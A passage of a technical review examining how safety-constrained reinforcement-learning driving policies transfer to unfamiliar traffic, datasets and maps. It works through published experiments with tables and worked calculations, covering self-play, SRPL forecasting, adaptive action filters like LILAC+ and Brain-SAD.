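The simulator records whether each drive ended at the goal, in a collision, at a standstill, off the road or by running out of time. These outcomes could help separate feasibility failures from dangerous driving, but the comparison between training sets counts only arrivals and doesn't include how often the filter intervened. It is therefore unclear whether the 84% failure rate in cut-outs arose because the filter missed the danger or because it left the car with no useful action.

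The other vehicles follow fixed paths, so the tests don't show how the policy would fare among drivers who react.

### Denser traffic at unseen intersections

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) changed the amount of traffic as well as the roads. They trained a car with DQN at seven unsignalized intersections in CARLA and tested it at three others. They penalized risk in the car's reward instead of setting a cost constraint. The penalty extends the RSS following distance to sideways gaps and oncoming vehicles. For crossing vehicles, it uses a version of time to collision that assumes both vehicles accelerate as hard as they can.

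The table compares the full reward with one that lacks the risk penalty. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum the scenario allows.

| | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success, with risk penalty | 73.1% | 60.6% | 48.4% |
| Success, without | 64.0% | 45.5% | 36.3% |
| Collisions, with risk penalty | 19.6% | 30.5% | 38.8% |
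| Collisions, without | 35.5% | 53.9% | 62.7% |
| Off-road, with risk penalty | 7.3% | 8.9% | 12.8% |
| Off-road, without | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The risk penalty reduced collisions at every density, but collisions still became more common as traffic got denser. The penalty made the car less sensitive to density in absolute terms but slightly more sensitive in relative terms. Between the lightest and heaviest traffic, the collision rate rose by 19 percentage points with the penalty and 27 without it, or by factors of 2.0 and 1.8 respectively.

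All the figures come from the unseen intersections, so the decline is due to traffic density, not unfamiliar intersections. Calculating a transfer gap would require results from the training intersections at the same densities.

The risk penalty also made the car leave the road more often. This penalty applies at every step near another vehicle, so the car may leave the road to keep its distance. In earlier experiments, cars left the road when the penalty for doing so was smaller than for a collision, but here the final penalty for leaving the road is at least as large as for any collision. Abouelazm and colleagues regard the extra departures as a necessary trade-off.

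The car with the complete reward almost never ran out of time, even in the densest traffic, so the test rules out excessive waiting as a form of feasibility failure. There is no limit, so compliance can't be assessed. If a tester recorded the risk measure before each crash, the order of events could show whether the measure or the policy failed.

### Self-play as a possible counterexample

Some of the best results so far on unfamiliar traffic come from a policy trained without a CMDP. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained the policy among copies of itself in a simulator called Gigaflow. They then tested it zero-shot on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks (Waymax is a simulator based on Waymo recordings). It outperformed the best previous system on each, even though those systems had been trained or designed for their particular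 benchmarks.

The variety in Gigaflow comes mainly from the drivers. It has only eight maps, with 136 kilometres of road in total, though the simulator randomly stretches, skews and reflects them. Up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, and one policy controls them all. Each agent receives its own random weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying red lights. When the policy controls an agent, it takes that agent's weights as input but not those of the others, so it has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic.

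An engineer can adjust these weights to change the car's driving style without retraining it. Changing a Lagrange multiplier after training has no such effect, as the earlier example of merging in dense traffic showed. Adjustable weights would let an engineer make the same car more cautious in a busy district. But a weight doesn't set a limit on crashes, so the engineer would still have to find a suitable setting by testing.

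Training also covered 1.6 billion kilometres and over a trillion state transitions, about two million times the number of steps in the safety experiments in *MetaDrive*. In a test where several lanes had to merge into one, cars in the far lane usually failed after 5 billion transitions of training, merged unreliably after 10 billion and merged reliably after 100 billion. A wide range of scenarios may have helped here but not in *Driver Dojo* because *Driver Dojo*'s cars had too little training.

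Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision in two of the benchmarks. In nuPlan, the car had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. In Waymax, the car had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they considered five of these avoidable and the car's fault. These are the team's own judgements, but even all 187 collisions amount to only 0.4% of the Waymax scenarios.

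These tests can reveal crashes and lack of progress, and therefore some specification and feasibility failures. They can't detect compliance failures, because the policy has no limit to violate. They can also miss some dangerous driving. For example, nuPlan's scoring ignores red-light violations, so a car could run a red light, avoid a crash by luck, and lose no points.

The results show that a driving policy can transfer well without a CMDP constraint, but not that leaving out the constraint helped, because the team didn't train a constrained version with the same variety and practice. The tests also took place entirely in simulation and largely left out recognising objects from sensor data.

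### Drivers who are not copies

A policy trained through self-play, where it drives among copies of itself, may learn behaviour that works only with those copies. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because such a policy may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained a driving policy in self-play on scenes from Waymo, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They then tested it on 10,000 held-out scenes, first among copies of itself and then among replayed human drivers. The roads and the policy were the same in both tests, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the other drivers.

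The self-play policy had a collision rate of 1.0% among copies of itself and 2.7% in recorded human traffic. Some of the increase was unavoidable, because a replayed car can hit the ego vehicle from behind. The ego vehicle caused collisions at a rate of 2.1%.

To remedy this, the researchers first trained a separate policy to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then repeated the self-play training with an added penalty when the new policy's action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. The rate of collisions caused by the ego vehicle fell to 0.7%, but the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. With three hours of recordings, the rates were 0.6% and 1.2%. With ten minutes, the overall collision rate rose to 3.9%, although fewer of the collisions were the ego vehicle's fault.

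The tests report collisions, departures from the road and progress along the route separately, so a car that stopped to avoid every conflict would count as a feasibility failure. These cars covered almost their entire routes. As in Gigaflow, there was no cost limit, so compliance was not tested. Cornelisse and colleagues used Waymo scenes for both training and testing, whereas the Gigaflow car was not trained on any of its three benchmarks.

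Memory may also help a policy cope with unfamiliar drivers. Delavari and colleagues cite an experiment in CARLA in which a policy with a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations, did better in unseen scenarios than a similar policy without one. However, the Gigaflow policy transferred well without such memory.

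## Tests between recorded-traffic datasets

Testing a policy on a different dataset of recorded traffic shows how well it drives on other real streets. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested constrained policies this way, using the Waymo recordings and the nuPlan recordings from Boston. They kept the simulator, the car, its sensors and the definition of cost the same, so any transfer gap should come from the roads and traffic.

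### Swapping the training data

They sampled 5,000 training scenarios and 1,000 test scenarios from each dataset. They trained five constrained algorithms on each training set, running each algorithm four times with a different random seed each time. Each run lasted 3.84 million time steps, or about four drives through each scenario if a scenario lasts 20 seconds at ten steps a second.

The table gives the average cost per scenario, using their event cost of 2 for a collision or road departure.

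| Algorithm | Waymo test, trained on nuPlan | Waymo test, trained on Waymo | nuPlan test, trained on Waymo | nuPlan test, trained on nuPlan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 2.12 | 2.00 | 2.13 | 3.26 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.49 | 2.03 | 2.85 | 1.57 |
| TRPO-PID | 2.95 | 1.15 | 9.70 | 2.49 |
| OnCRPO | 7.61 | 2.61 | 2.50 | 1.56 |
| P3O | 2.22 | 1.96 | 3.23 | 3.24 |
| Average | 3.68 | 1.95 | 4.08 | 2.42 |

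In tests on Waymo, all five algorithms had a higher cost when trained on nuPlan. The increases for CPO and P3O are within the margin of error, which is about 0.6 or 0.7 given how much cost varied between scenarios. The other three increases are well outside it.

In tests on nuPlan, training on Waymo instead of nuPlan nearly quadrupled TRPO-PID's cost, raised the cost of PPO-Lagrangian and OnCRPO, and made no difference to P3O's. CPO did better when trained on Waymo, but its nuPlan-trained policy was a weak baseline, with the highest cost of the five on nuPlan.

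These margins of error don't include variation between training runs, which can produce quite different policies, as CPO's uneven results in the *MetaDrive* tests showed. Keswani and Bhattacharyya don't report the four seeds separately, so a single bad run could have caused an extreme result such as TRPO-PID's 9.70.

A high average cost doesn't always mean frequent accidents. On Waymo, OnCRPO's nuPlan-trained policy had almost three times the average cost of its Waymo-trained policy, yet it reached its destination more often (90% of scenarios against 82%) and left the road less often (16% against 22%). Cost is added at every time step of a violation, so a long violation adds more to the total than a short one. A cost of 60 in one scenario out of eight and zero in the rest would roughly match the average and spread of the nuPlan-trained policy's costs. At 2 per step, 60 corresponds to three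 seconds off the road or in contact with another vehicle. The paper doesn't report the costs of collisions and road departures separately, so it's unclear which kind of violation increased.

The paper also gives no numerical cost limit, so its results show which policies had higher costs but not which ones broke their constraint, in either familiar or new traffic. All of them drove much less safely than people. Replaying the human driver's path had an average cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan, while the best policies trained on those datasets averaged 1.15 and 1.56. Much of the cost in new traffic therefore reflects weak driving that was already present in familiar traffic.

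### Forecasting the next violation

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested a possible remedy, Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL), in which a second network predicts how soon the car will next violate its constraint. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, where they argue that early penalties can make a program overestimate danger everywhere and stop exploring. In their introductory example, a program had to cross a small island without entering the water. It learned to reach the goal when its observations included the distance to the nearest water, but otherwise it moved back and forth between a few squares near the start.

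A car on a real street has no such ready-made measure of danger, so SRPL learns one while the policy trains:

1. Drive a scenario with the current policy, and record the state and cost at each step.
2. Work backwards from the end, labelling each state with the number of steps until the next violation. Use 60 as the label if the violation is further away than that or never comes.
3. Group the labels in pairs, which gives 30 bins, and store the labelled states.
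4. Train the forecasting network to assign a high probability to the correct bin for each stored state.
5. Add the network's 30 probabilities to the car's usual observation, and update the policy with a constrained algorithm such as CPO.

If the car hits another vehicle at step 100, the state at step 90 gets the label 10, which falls in the sixth bin. The state at step 30 gets the label 60, the same as a state in a drive with no collision. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct bin, so raising that probability from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 1.39 to 0.69.

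The policy still has to learn what to do with the forecast. SRPL doesn't block actions or change the cost limit, so it can be combined with any of the five algorithms. These were the results on the unfamiliar dataset:

| Training → test | Algorithm | Cost, plain | Cost, SRPL | Success, plain | Success, SRPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuPlan → Waymo | CPO | 2.12 | 2.63 | 76% | 72% |
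| nuPlan → Waymo | PPO-Lagrangian | 3.49 | 1.45 | 75% | 60% |
| nuPlan → Waymo | TRPO-PID | 2.95 | 5.43 | 42% | 69% |
| nuPlan → Waymo | OnCRPO | 7.61 | 3.81 | 90% | 71% |
| nuPlan → Waymo | P3O | 2.22 | 2.68 | 74% | 92% |
| Waymo → nuPlan | CPO | 2.13 | 0.86 | 79% | 83% |
| Waymo → nuPlan | PPO-Lagrangian | 2.85 | 1.61 | 65% | 49% |
| Waymo → nuPlan | TRPO-PID | 9.70 | 3.25 | 56% | 65% |
| Waymo → nuPlan | OnCRPO | 2.50 | 4.56 | 75% | 77% |
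| Waymo → nuPlan | P3O | 3.23 | 1.79 | 75% | 56% |

SRPL lowered cost in six of the ten comparisons, but the success rate also rose in only two of those. SRPL improved one measure and worsened the other in seven comparisons, and it worsened both for CPO trained on nuPlan.

PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost with SRPL in both directions, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend this combination when safety matters most. On Waymo, however, SRPL cut the distance PPO-Lagrangian drove from 73% to 37% of the human driver's, and it left the road more often, in 40% of scenarios instead of 24%. On nuPlan, the policy with SRPL neither reached its destination nor left the road in at least 47% of scenarios, so it may often have stopped or driven too slowly.

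*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) does not count a low cost as evidence of safe driving when the policy also earns almost no reward, because a car that barely moves rarely meets an obstacle. PPO-Lagrangian with SRPL made less progress, but its reward did not fall that low. Its cost per completed drive fell from 4.7 to 2.4 on Waymo and from 4.4 to 3.3 on nuPlan, so the lost progress explains only part of the drop in cost.

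SRPL also lowered cost in seven of ten comparisons on familiar traffic, so a lower cost on new traffic doesn't show that SRPL helps with transfer in particular. A better test compares a policy trained elsewhere with one trained on the test dataset, both using SRPL. Compared with the plain algorithms, SRPL improved the transferred policy's relative cost in five cases and worsened it in five.

The forecasts may also be specific to the training traffic. Mani and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in a robot navigation task, where they reused a forecasting network from another task without retraining it. The robot learned faster than with plain CPO, but eventually did worse than a robot whose network had trained on the new task from the start. They attribute the worse result to the dangers being in different places in the two tasks. Further training on the new task removed the disadvantage,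 but a zero-shot test doesn't allow further training.

Mani and colleagues also acknowledge that SRPL overlooks distant danger. If a long single track leads to an unavoidable hazard, SRPL treats the track's entrance as safe because the violation is many steps away. In the driving experiments, the 60-step horizon covers about six seconds at ten steps a second. The network took 52 milliseconds per forecast, about half the length of a step.

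Keswani and Bhattacharyya used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare each plain algorithm with its SRPL version on the same 1,000 scenarios. Five of the six cost reductions in new traffic were statistically significant. The test accounts for variation between scenarios but not between training runs, so it can't show that SRPL would help again with new seeds. They also did not test the differences between policies trained on the two datasets.

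The reported effect sizes also look too large. For PPO-Lagrangian on familiar Waymo traffic, SRPL raised the success rate from 81% to 90%, and the paper gives an effect size of 0.85. With the paper's formula and 1,000 scenarios, a nine-point difference can't produce an effect size above about 0.3. The calculation may have left out scenarios where both versions had the same outcome.

SRPL gave a clearer benefit with noisy sensors. In the noise test described earlier, plain CPO's cost rose above 10, while adding SRPL kept it below 3 at every noise level. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the forecasts make the car's actions steadier. The traffic in that test was familiar, so the result isn't evidence of better transfer.

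### Whether variety explains the uneven transfer

Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that Waymo-trained policies transfer better than nuPlan-trained ones, probably because the Waymo scenarios are more diverse. Success rates support the claim about transfer. Averaged over the five plain algorithms, policies tested on Waymo succeeded 10 percentage points less often when trained on nuPlan instead of Waymo, and left the road 10 points more often. Policies tested on nuPlan succeeded 5 points less often when trained on Waymo instead of nuPlan, but also left the road 5 points less often.

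The results for cost are less consistent. The average increase was almost the same in both directions, 1.73 on Waymo and 1.66 on nuPlan, but only because of one algorithm, TRPO-PID. Without it, the increases would be 1.71 and 0.27.

*V-Max* reports a similar asymmetry for unconstrained policies trained with SAC on Waymo, nuPlan or both, with three seeds each. The car lost a fixed number of points for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light, and any of these ended the episode. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in each way, with red-light violations calculated by subtraction.

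| Test | Training | Collision | Off-road | Red light | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Waymo | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Waymo | nuPlan | 7.3 | 1.3 | 14.6 | 23.2 |
| Waymo | Both | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| nuPlan | nuPlan | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| nuPlan | Waymo | 1.9 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| nuPlan | Both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

Red-light violations account for most of the transfer gap in both directions. Some may result from differences in how the datasets record traffic lights. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, note that Waymo has few traffic-light labels. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's cost doesn't include red lights, so the closest comparison is the combined rate of collisions and road departures. Training on the other dataset raised that rate by 6.0 percentage points on Waymo and 0.4 on nuPlan.

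This policy had no cost limit or multiplier, so the asymmetry can arise without a constraint. A constraint could still make a transfer gap larger or smaller, but comparing the two experiments can't show by how much. The *V-Max* policy trained for 25 million steps, more than six times as long, and drove among cars that replayed their recorded paths without reacting to it. It also had a more suitable network, which used attention to process nearby vehicles and the road. With a simpler network that didn't process these inputs separately, *V-Max*'s failure rate on familiar Waymo traffic was 30%, higher than the attention network's rate after moving from nuPlan to Waymo.

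Training the same SAC policy with and without a cost limit on each dataset would remove these differences. No published study appears to have done this with *V-Max* or any other simulator. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested constrained policies, including PPO-Lagrangian, on unseen driving scenes that were harder than usual. But the scenes and the training data both came from the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark, so the test doesn't measure transfer between datasets.

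The two experiments agree, which makes the asymmetry more credible but doesn't show that variety causes it. Keswani and Bhattacharyya point out that Waymo scenarios have more vehicles, longer routes (130 metres on average, against 90) and more intersections, but these averages don't measure how much the scenarios differ from one another.

The datasets also differ in other ways. Keswani and Bhattacharyya converted the recordings with the software *ScenarioNet*. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), who introduced that software, found traffic cones or barriers in every Boston scenario and none in the Waymo scenarios. A car trained on Waymo would therefore encounter cones for the first time in the nuPlan test. With only two datasets, any of these differences could be the cause.

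Li and colleagues provide better evidence that a varied mix can help. They used PPO to train cars on 40,000 recorded Boston scenarios, 40,000 scenarios generated by rule, or 20,000 of each, and tested them on 5,000 other Boston scenarios. Cars trained on the mixture had the highest success rate. Almost every generated road had bends, compared with about a fifth of the recorded ones, and cars trained on the mixture left the road least often. Cars trained only on generated scenarios did worse than those trained only on Boston scenarios because they drove too slowly and ran out of time.

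Mixing datasets also worked in the *V-Max* experiment. On each dataset, the policy trained on both had a failure rate within about one percentage point of the policy trained on that dataset alone. An engineer with recordings from the new city could therefore avoid most of this transfer gap by including them in training, at least for an unconstrained policy.

### New maps without new training traffic

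Changing the dataset normally changes both the roads and how other drivers behave. Wu and colleagues at Applied Intuition changed only the maps used in training. Their simulator, TerraZero, takes road layouts from Waymo, nuPlan or CARLA and generates its own traffic on them. Unconstrained policies learn in this simulator by self-play alongside scripted road users, with randomly varied vehicle sizes, handling and reward weights.

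The researchers trained five policies, each on a different set of maps. They tested each one zero-shot on Waymo and on four nuPlan cities, where other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. The safety score was the worst of four results: collisions, staying on the road, driving direction and time to collision.

A policy's average score depended little on its training maps, ranging from 0.722 to 0.740, but varied much more between test locations. The average was 0.54 in Las Vegas and 0.82 to 0.83 in the other nuPlan cities. Even the policy trained only on Las Vegas maps had no advantage there. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, a policy trained only on American maps drove as realistically as one whose training included Singapore.

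Each combination of training maps and test location had only about 100 scenarios, so a difference of a few hundredths could go unnoticed, but transfer gaps as large as those in *V-Max* would probably have been visible. Their absence suggests that the larger gaps in the other experiments come more from differences in traffic than from road layout. However, TerraZero's randomised training may also have prepared its policies for unfamiliar roads, and the experiment did not include policies trained without randomisation.

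Wu and colleagues also found that errors in converted maps can make driving look worse than it is. Misplaced road edges in Boston and Pittsburgh often led their software to record human drivers as leaving the road. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's nuPlan scenarios all come from Boston, but replayed human drivers left the road in only 1% of them, so this error is unlikely to explain their results.

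## Constraints that change with the traffic scene

Retraining on recordings from a new city can close much of the transfer gap, but traffic also changes during a single drive, when there is no time to retrain. A motorway can go from clear to congested within a few kilometres, and drivers in one district may leave shorter gaps than drivers in the next. Several research teams have therefore built constraints that keep the goal of avoiding collisions but adjust thresholds, such as the minimum gap, to conditions like traffic density and how aggressively others drive.

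For example, an engineer could require a headway of 1.5 seconds in light traffic and 2.5 seconds in dense traffic. One constraint then covers both, but only if the car can tell which kind of traffic it is in. The constraint may then depend less on the training traffic, or that dependence may only move to the part of the system that recognises the kind of traffic.

### How LILAC+ sets its thresholds

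Tomashevskiy built LILAC+, an action filter with adjustable thresholds that works alongside a learned policy. It repeats six steps throughout the drive.

1. Detect the current context, which consists of traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise.
2. Forecast the context over the next H time steps, using counts of how often one context has followed another.
3. Set thresholds for the gap ahead, the gap to merge into, the time to collision and the closing speed.
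4. Compare how fast the context is changing with how fast the car can adapt, and tighten the thresholds if the context is changing faster.
5. Convert the unused part of the episode's cost limit into a maximum cost for the next action.
6. Carry out the policy's proposed action if it passes every test. Otherwise, substitute a permitted action or a cautious fallback.

The comparison in step 4 is a ratio:

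ρ = v_req / v_cap, where v_req = (distance between the present and forecast contexts) / H

Tomashevskiy estimates the car's capacity to adapt, v_cap, from the largest recent change of context after which the filter found permitted actions again without using its fallback. Suppose the forecast context differs from the present one by 0.6 on some scale, and H is 10 steps, so v_req is 0.06 per step. If v_cap is 0.04, then the ratio of v_req to v_cap, ρ, is 1.5 and the filter tightens its thresholds. The designer has to choose the scale, which means deciding whether a change from light to dense traffic is larger than a change from calm to aggressive drivers.

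The forecast gives extra weight to the context staying the same. Suppose light traffic has an 83% chance of continuing at the next step and a 17% chance of becoming dense. A forecaster that picks the more likely context at each step will predict light traffic indefinitely. The required speed is then zero, and the filter doesn't prepare for dense traffic until recent observations point to a change. The forecaster also has no counts for kinds of traffic the car has never encountered.

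### Rationing the remaining cost

Step 5 turns a limit on a whole episode into a limit on one action. The highest cost the filter allows for the next action is

τ = (B / N) × 1 / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1))

B is the unused part of the cost limit and N is the number of steps left. R is a risk score that rises with density, aggressiveness and sensor noise. The constants α and β set how strongly the risk score and the speed of change reduce the threshold.

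In an invented example, the car has 6 units of cost left for 40 steps, or 0.15 per step if split evenly. If α and β are both 1, R is 0.5 and ρ is 1.5, the divisor is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the threshold is 0.075. The filter then rejects an action with an estimated cost of 0.1. In light traffic, with R at 0.1 and ρ below 1, the threshold is 0.136 and the filter accepts the same action.

The car keeps any allowance it doesn't use. If it incurs the full permitted cost at each of 20 dangerous steps, it has about 4.26 units left for the other 20, or 0.21 per step if split evenly. The formula therefore leaves the allowance for easier traffic. In the earlier example of following and turning, the car under the Lagrangian method instead took its risks at turns, where they earned the most reward.

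Adjusting the threshold this way works only with a graded proxy cost. If the cost were 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, thresholds of 0.075 and 0.136 would reject exactly the same actions. The formula can also make the constraint infeasible. If other vehicles are so close that every action has a cost of at least 0.1, a threshold of 0.075 rules out every action, and the car has to use its fallback.

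### Results in merging traffic

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a merging task in highway-env, a simple driving simulator, while varying all three parts of the context. The table gives averages over 30 runs under the strongest changes. Violations are the number of time steps at which the car broke a safety rule, and clearance is the space around the car.

| Constraint | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
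| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 | 1,857 |
| Fixed thresholds | 4.76 | 119.48 | 2,024 |
| Adaptive thresholds | 1.55 | 109.70 | 1,913 |

Fixed thresholds achieved 98% of the reduction in violations that adaptive thresholds did. Adaptation removed two thirds of the remaining violations, but it reduced reward by 3 points for each one, compared with about 0.4 points for each violation that fixed thresholds prevented.

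A stricter fixed constraint might have done as well, since it would probably also lower both violations and reward, but the experiment didn't include one. LILAC+ kept less space around the car than the fixed constraint did and still had fewer violations, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply stricter.

The published standard deviation for the adaptive violations is only 0.01. Whole-number counts that average 1.55 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.5, so each run's count is presumably an average over many episodes. Tomashevskiy also tested context changes that the car had not encountered in training, but did not report separate violation counts for them.

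### When the car misreads the context

In these tests, the context detector read the density, aggressiveness and noise from the simulator's own settings, so it could describe even unfamiliar traffic correctly. On a real road, the car would have to judge how aggressive other drivers are by watching them. If it had to observe ten vehicles and 720 passed per hour, it would need 50 seconds, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second reaches the end of a 300-metre slip road in 15.

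If the detector mistakes dense traffic for light, the thresholds will be too loose, and the car may satisfy them and still crash. If it mistakes light traffic for dense, the car will make less progress or run out of permitted actions. A fixed constraint can't fail this way. Suppose LILAC+ had 20 violations in any run where it used the wrong thresholds, and 1.55 otherwise. It would do worse than the fixed constraint if it misread the context in more than 17% of runs.

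Tomashevskiy lists inaccurate detection and forecasting among the system's limitations but doesn't measure their effects. A tester could measure them by adding errors to the detector's readings. Until then, the merging results show only how well adaptive thresholds work when the car already has correct information about the kind of traffic it is in.

### One filter for four driving tasks

LILAC+ was tested only on merging. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) applied a simpler filter to four tasks in the same simulator. This filter divides the unused cost limit evenly among the remaining steps, then multiplies the result by a factor that falls when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. If the policy proposes an action whose cost is too high, the filter substitutes the action with the lowest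 predicted risk.

Every task uses the same calculation with different inputs. The table gives the cost and context for each task, along with the collision rates without and with the filter.

| Task | Cost rises near | Context signal | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging | merging and adjacent vehicles | traffic density, variation in gaps | 11.2% | 1.2% |
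| Motorway | vehicles ahead and alongside | lane density, variation in speed | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Intersection | vehicles at crossing points | crossing density, variation in approach | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Racetrack | road edges or unsafe bends | distance to edge, variation in curvature | 8.6% | 0.3% |

An engineer has to write a new cost, context signal and fallback rule for each task, so the constraint is still largely tied to a scenario through the definitions supplied to the filter. A car that left a motorway and came to a junction would have to switch definitions on the way. The experiments don't test this because each covers a single task.

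The same policy drove with and without the filter, so the filter explains the fall in collisions. But the experiments didn't include a filter with fixed thresholds, so they can't show whether adapting the thresholds helped.

In merging, the filtered car's collision rate rose about 40-fold, from 0.05% in constant traffic to 1.98% under the largest changes. Over the same range, the unfiltered car's rate fell from 10% to 2.5%, so the filter made little difference under the largest changes.

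The figures may contain errors. In three of the four merging conditions, the unfiltered car's collision rates (0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254) have the same leading digits as its minimum distances (12.31, 19.92 and 25.41), which is very unlikely for two unrelated measurements. Many of the published standard deviations also repeat from one measure to another.

### How Brain-SAD predicts danger

Rong and colleagues built Brain-SAD in response to fixed constraints. The system predicts what will happen next, rather than sorting traffic into contexts, and uses the predicted danger to choose between a policy for ordinary driving and one for emergencies.

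1. Several neural networks predict how the scene will develop over the next few steps if the car takes a given action.
2. The system combines the predicted risk of collision with the uncertainty of the predictions to produce a "fear" score.
3. A high fear score adds to a running "nervousness" signal, and a low one adds to a "calmness" signal.
4. The ordinary policy drives if calmness is higher, and the emergency policy drives if nervousness is higher.

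The nervousness and calmness signals take time to respond. Suppose that at each step, nervousness becomes 80% of its previous value plus 20% of the new fear score, and calmness is updated the same way using one minus the fear score. The car starts with nervousness at 0.2 and calmness at 0.8, and fear suddenly rises to 0.9. Nervousness overtakes calmness at the third step, when they reach 0.54 and 0.46. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in that time. Brain-SAD learns these percentages during training, so how quickly it reacts also depends on the training traffic.

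The ordinary policy combines the fear score with an estimate of future cost and keeps the total below a fixed limit. The emergency policy looks for neighbours that are approaching, are closer than a fixed distance and have a time to collision below a fixed threshold. For each one, it calculates the braking needed to keep a minimum distance:

required braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − minimum distance))

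Suppose the minimum distance is 4 metres. One neighbour is 20 metres away and closing at 8 metres per second, which requires braking at 2 metres per second squared. Another is 12 metres away and closing at 6 metres per second, which requires 2.25 metres per second squared. To satisfy both constraints, the car must brake at 2.25 metres per second squared or harder, and the filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

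This boundary moves as the neighbours move, but the formula and its thresholds are fixed. The motorway filter described earlier also required different braking for different gaps. The learned predictions are a more substantial change, because a trained network could predict that a car slowing beside a side road is about to turn, whereas a fixed rule might treat it as continuing on its course.

But the network learns that association from the training traffic. If drivers elsewhere turn without slowing first, it may predict no danger. Including uncertainty in the fear score could make the car more cautious in unfamiliar traffic, if the networks estimate their own uncertainty reliably there. Rong and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained and scored every system on the same scenes.

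### Brain-SAD's results and the comparison with FNI-RL

Rong and colleagues criticise the fear score used in FNI-RL, an earlier method. They describe FNI-RL as training two policies against each other. One earns reward while keeping its total fear within a limit, and the other is trained to maximise that fear.

They reran FNI-RL and other systems at junctions without traffic lights in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The moderate junction had three streams of traffic and one car that turned suddenly from the side. The busy junction had five streams and two such cars. A longer test covered six junctions in a row but excluded SafeAuto, SimLingo and Hybrid-Driving, which use language models. The table gives the success rates.

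| System | Moderate junction | Busy junction | Six junctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-SAD | 97.6% | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| FNI-RL | 96.7% | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| SafeAuto | 96.7% | 96.7% | not tested |
| SimLingo | 95.8% | 96.3% | not tested |
| Hybrid-Driving | 97.1% | 95.8% | not tested |

Each figure covers 450 training episodes, so the differences are smaller than they look. At the busy junction, Brain-SAD had 13 collisions, SafeAuto had 15 and FNI-RL had about 29. Over six junctions, Brain-SAD had 27 failures and FNI-RL had 35, a difference that could be due to chance. The totals also include early episodes, when the policies were still learning, so a system that learns faster has a lower total even if it ends up no safer.

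Rong and colleagues count any episode without a collision as a success, including one where the car waits until time runs out. Brain-SAD had the shortest average completion time of the 15 systems at both single junctions, so it wasn't waiting. Rong and colleagues describe its driving as somewhat aggressive, and at the busy junction its median time to collision was 1.10 seconds, compared with 1.31 for SafeAuto.

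They also removed parts of Brain-SAD to see which ones mattered. These are the success rates at the moderate junction:

| Version | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 97.6% |
| Ordinary policy only | 97.3% |
| Ordinary policy only, without its fear constraint | 93.6% |
| Both policies, without predictions to choose between them | 96.0% |
| Emergency policy only | 93.3% |
| Emergency policy only, without its boundary | 82.0% |

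The fear constraint seems to matter most for the ordinary policy, where it prevented about 17 collisions in 450 episodes. Adding the emergency policy prevented only one more. But these tests compare a changing constraint with no constraint. Testing whether the change itself helps would require a fixed constraint that uses the same observations.

### Priorities that change during training

A car may also face several dangers that call for opposite responses. If a cyclist cuts across while another vehicle follows closely behind, braking avoids the cyclist but risks a rear-end collision. With an ordinary Lagrangian method, the two costs can push the policy in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, give each cost a weight between 0 and 1 that changes from step to step:

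w = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = ln λ + p + 3v

Here λ is the cost's Lagrange multiplier and p is a fixed preference for protecting that kind of road user. The value of p is 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for a vehicle alongside and −2 for the vehicle behind. The term v measures the immediate danger, based on any current violation and the extra cost the action is likely to bring.

If every multiplier is 1 and there is no immediate danger, the weights are 0.50 for the cyclist, 0.18 for the vehicle alongside and 0.12 for the one behind. If v rises to 1 for the vehicle behind, its weight becomes 0.73. The policy then learns mainly from that danger, even though the cyclist normally has priority.

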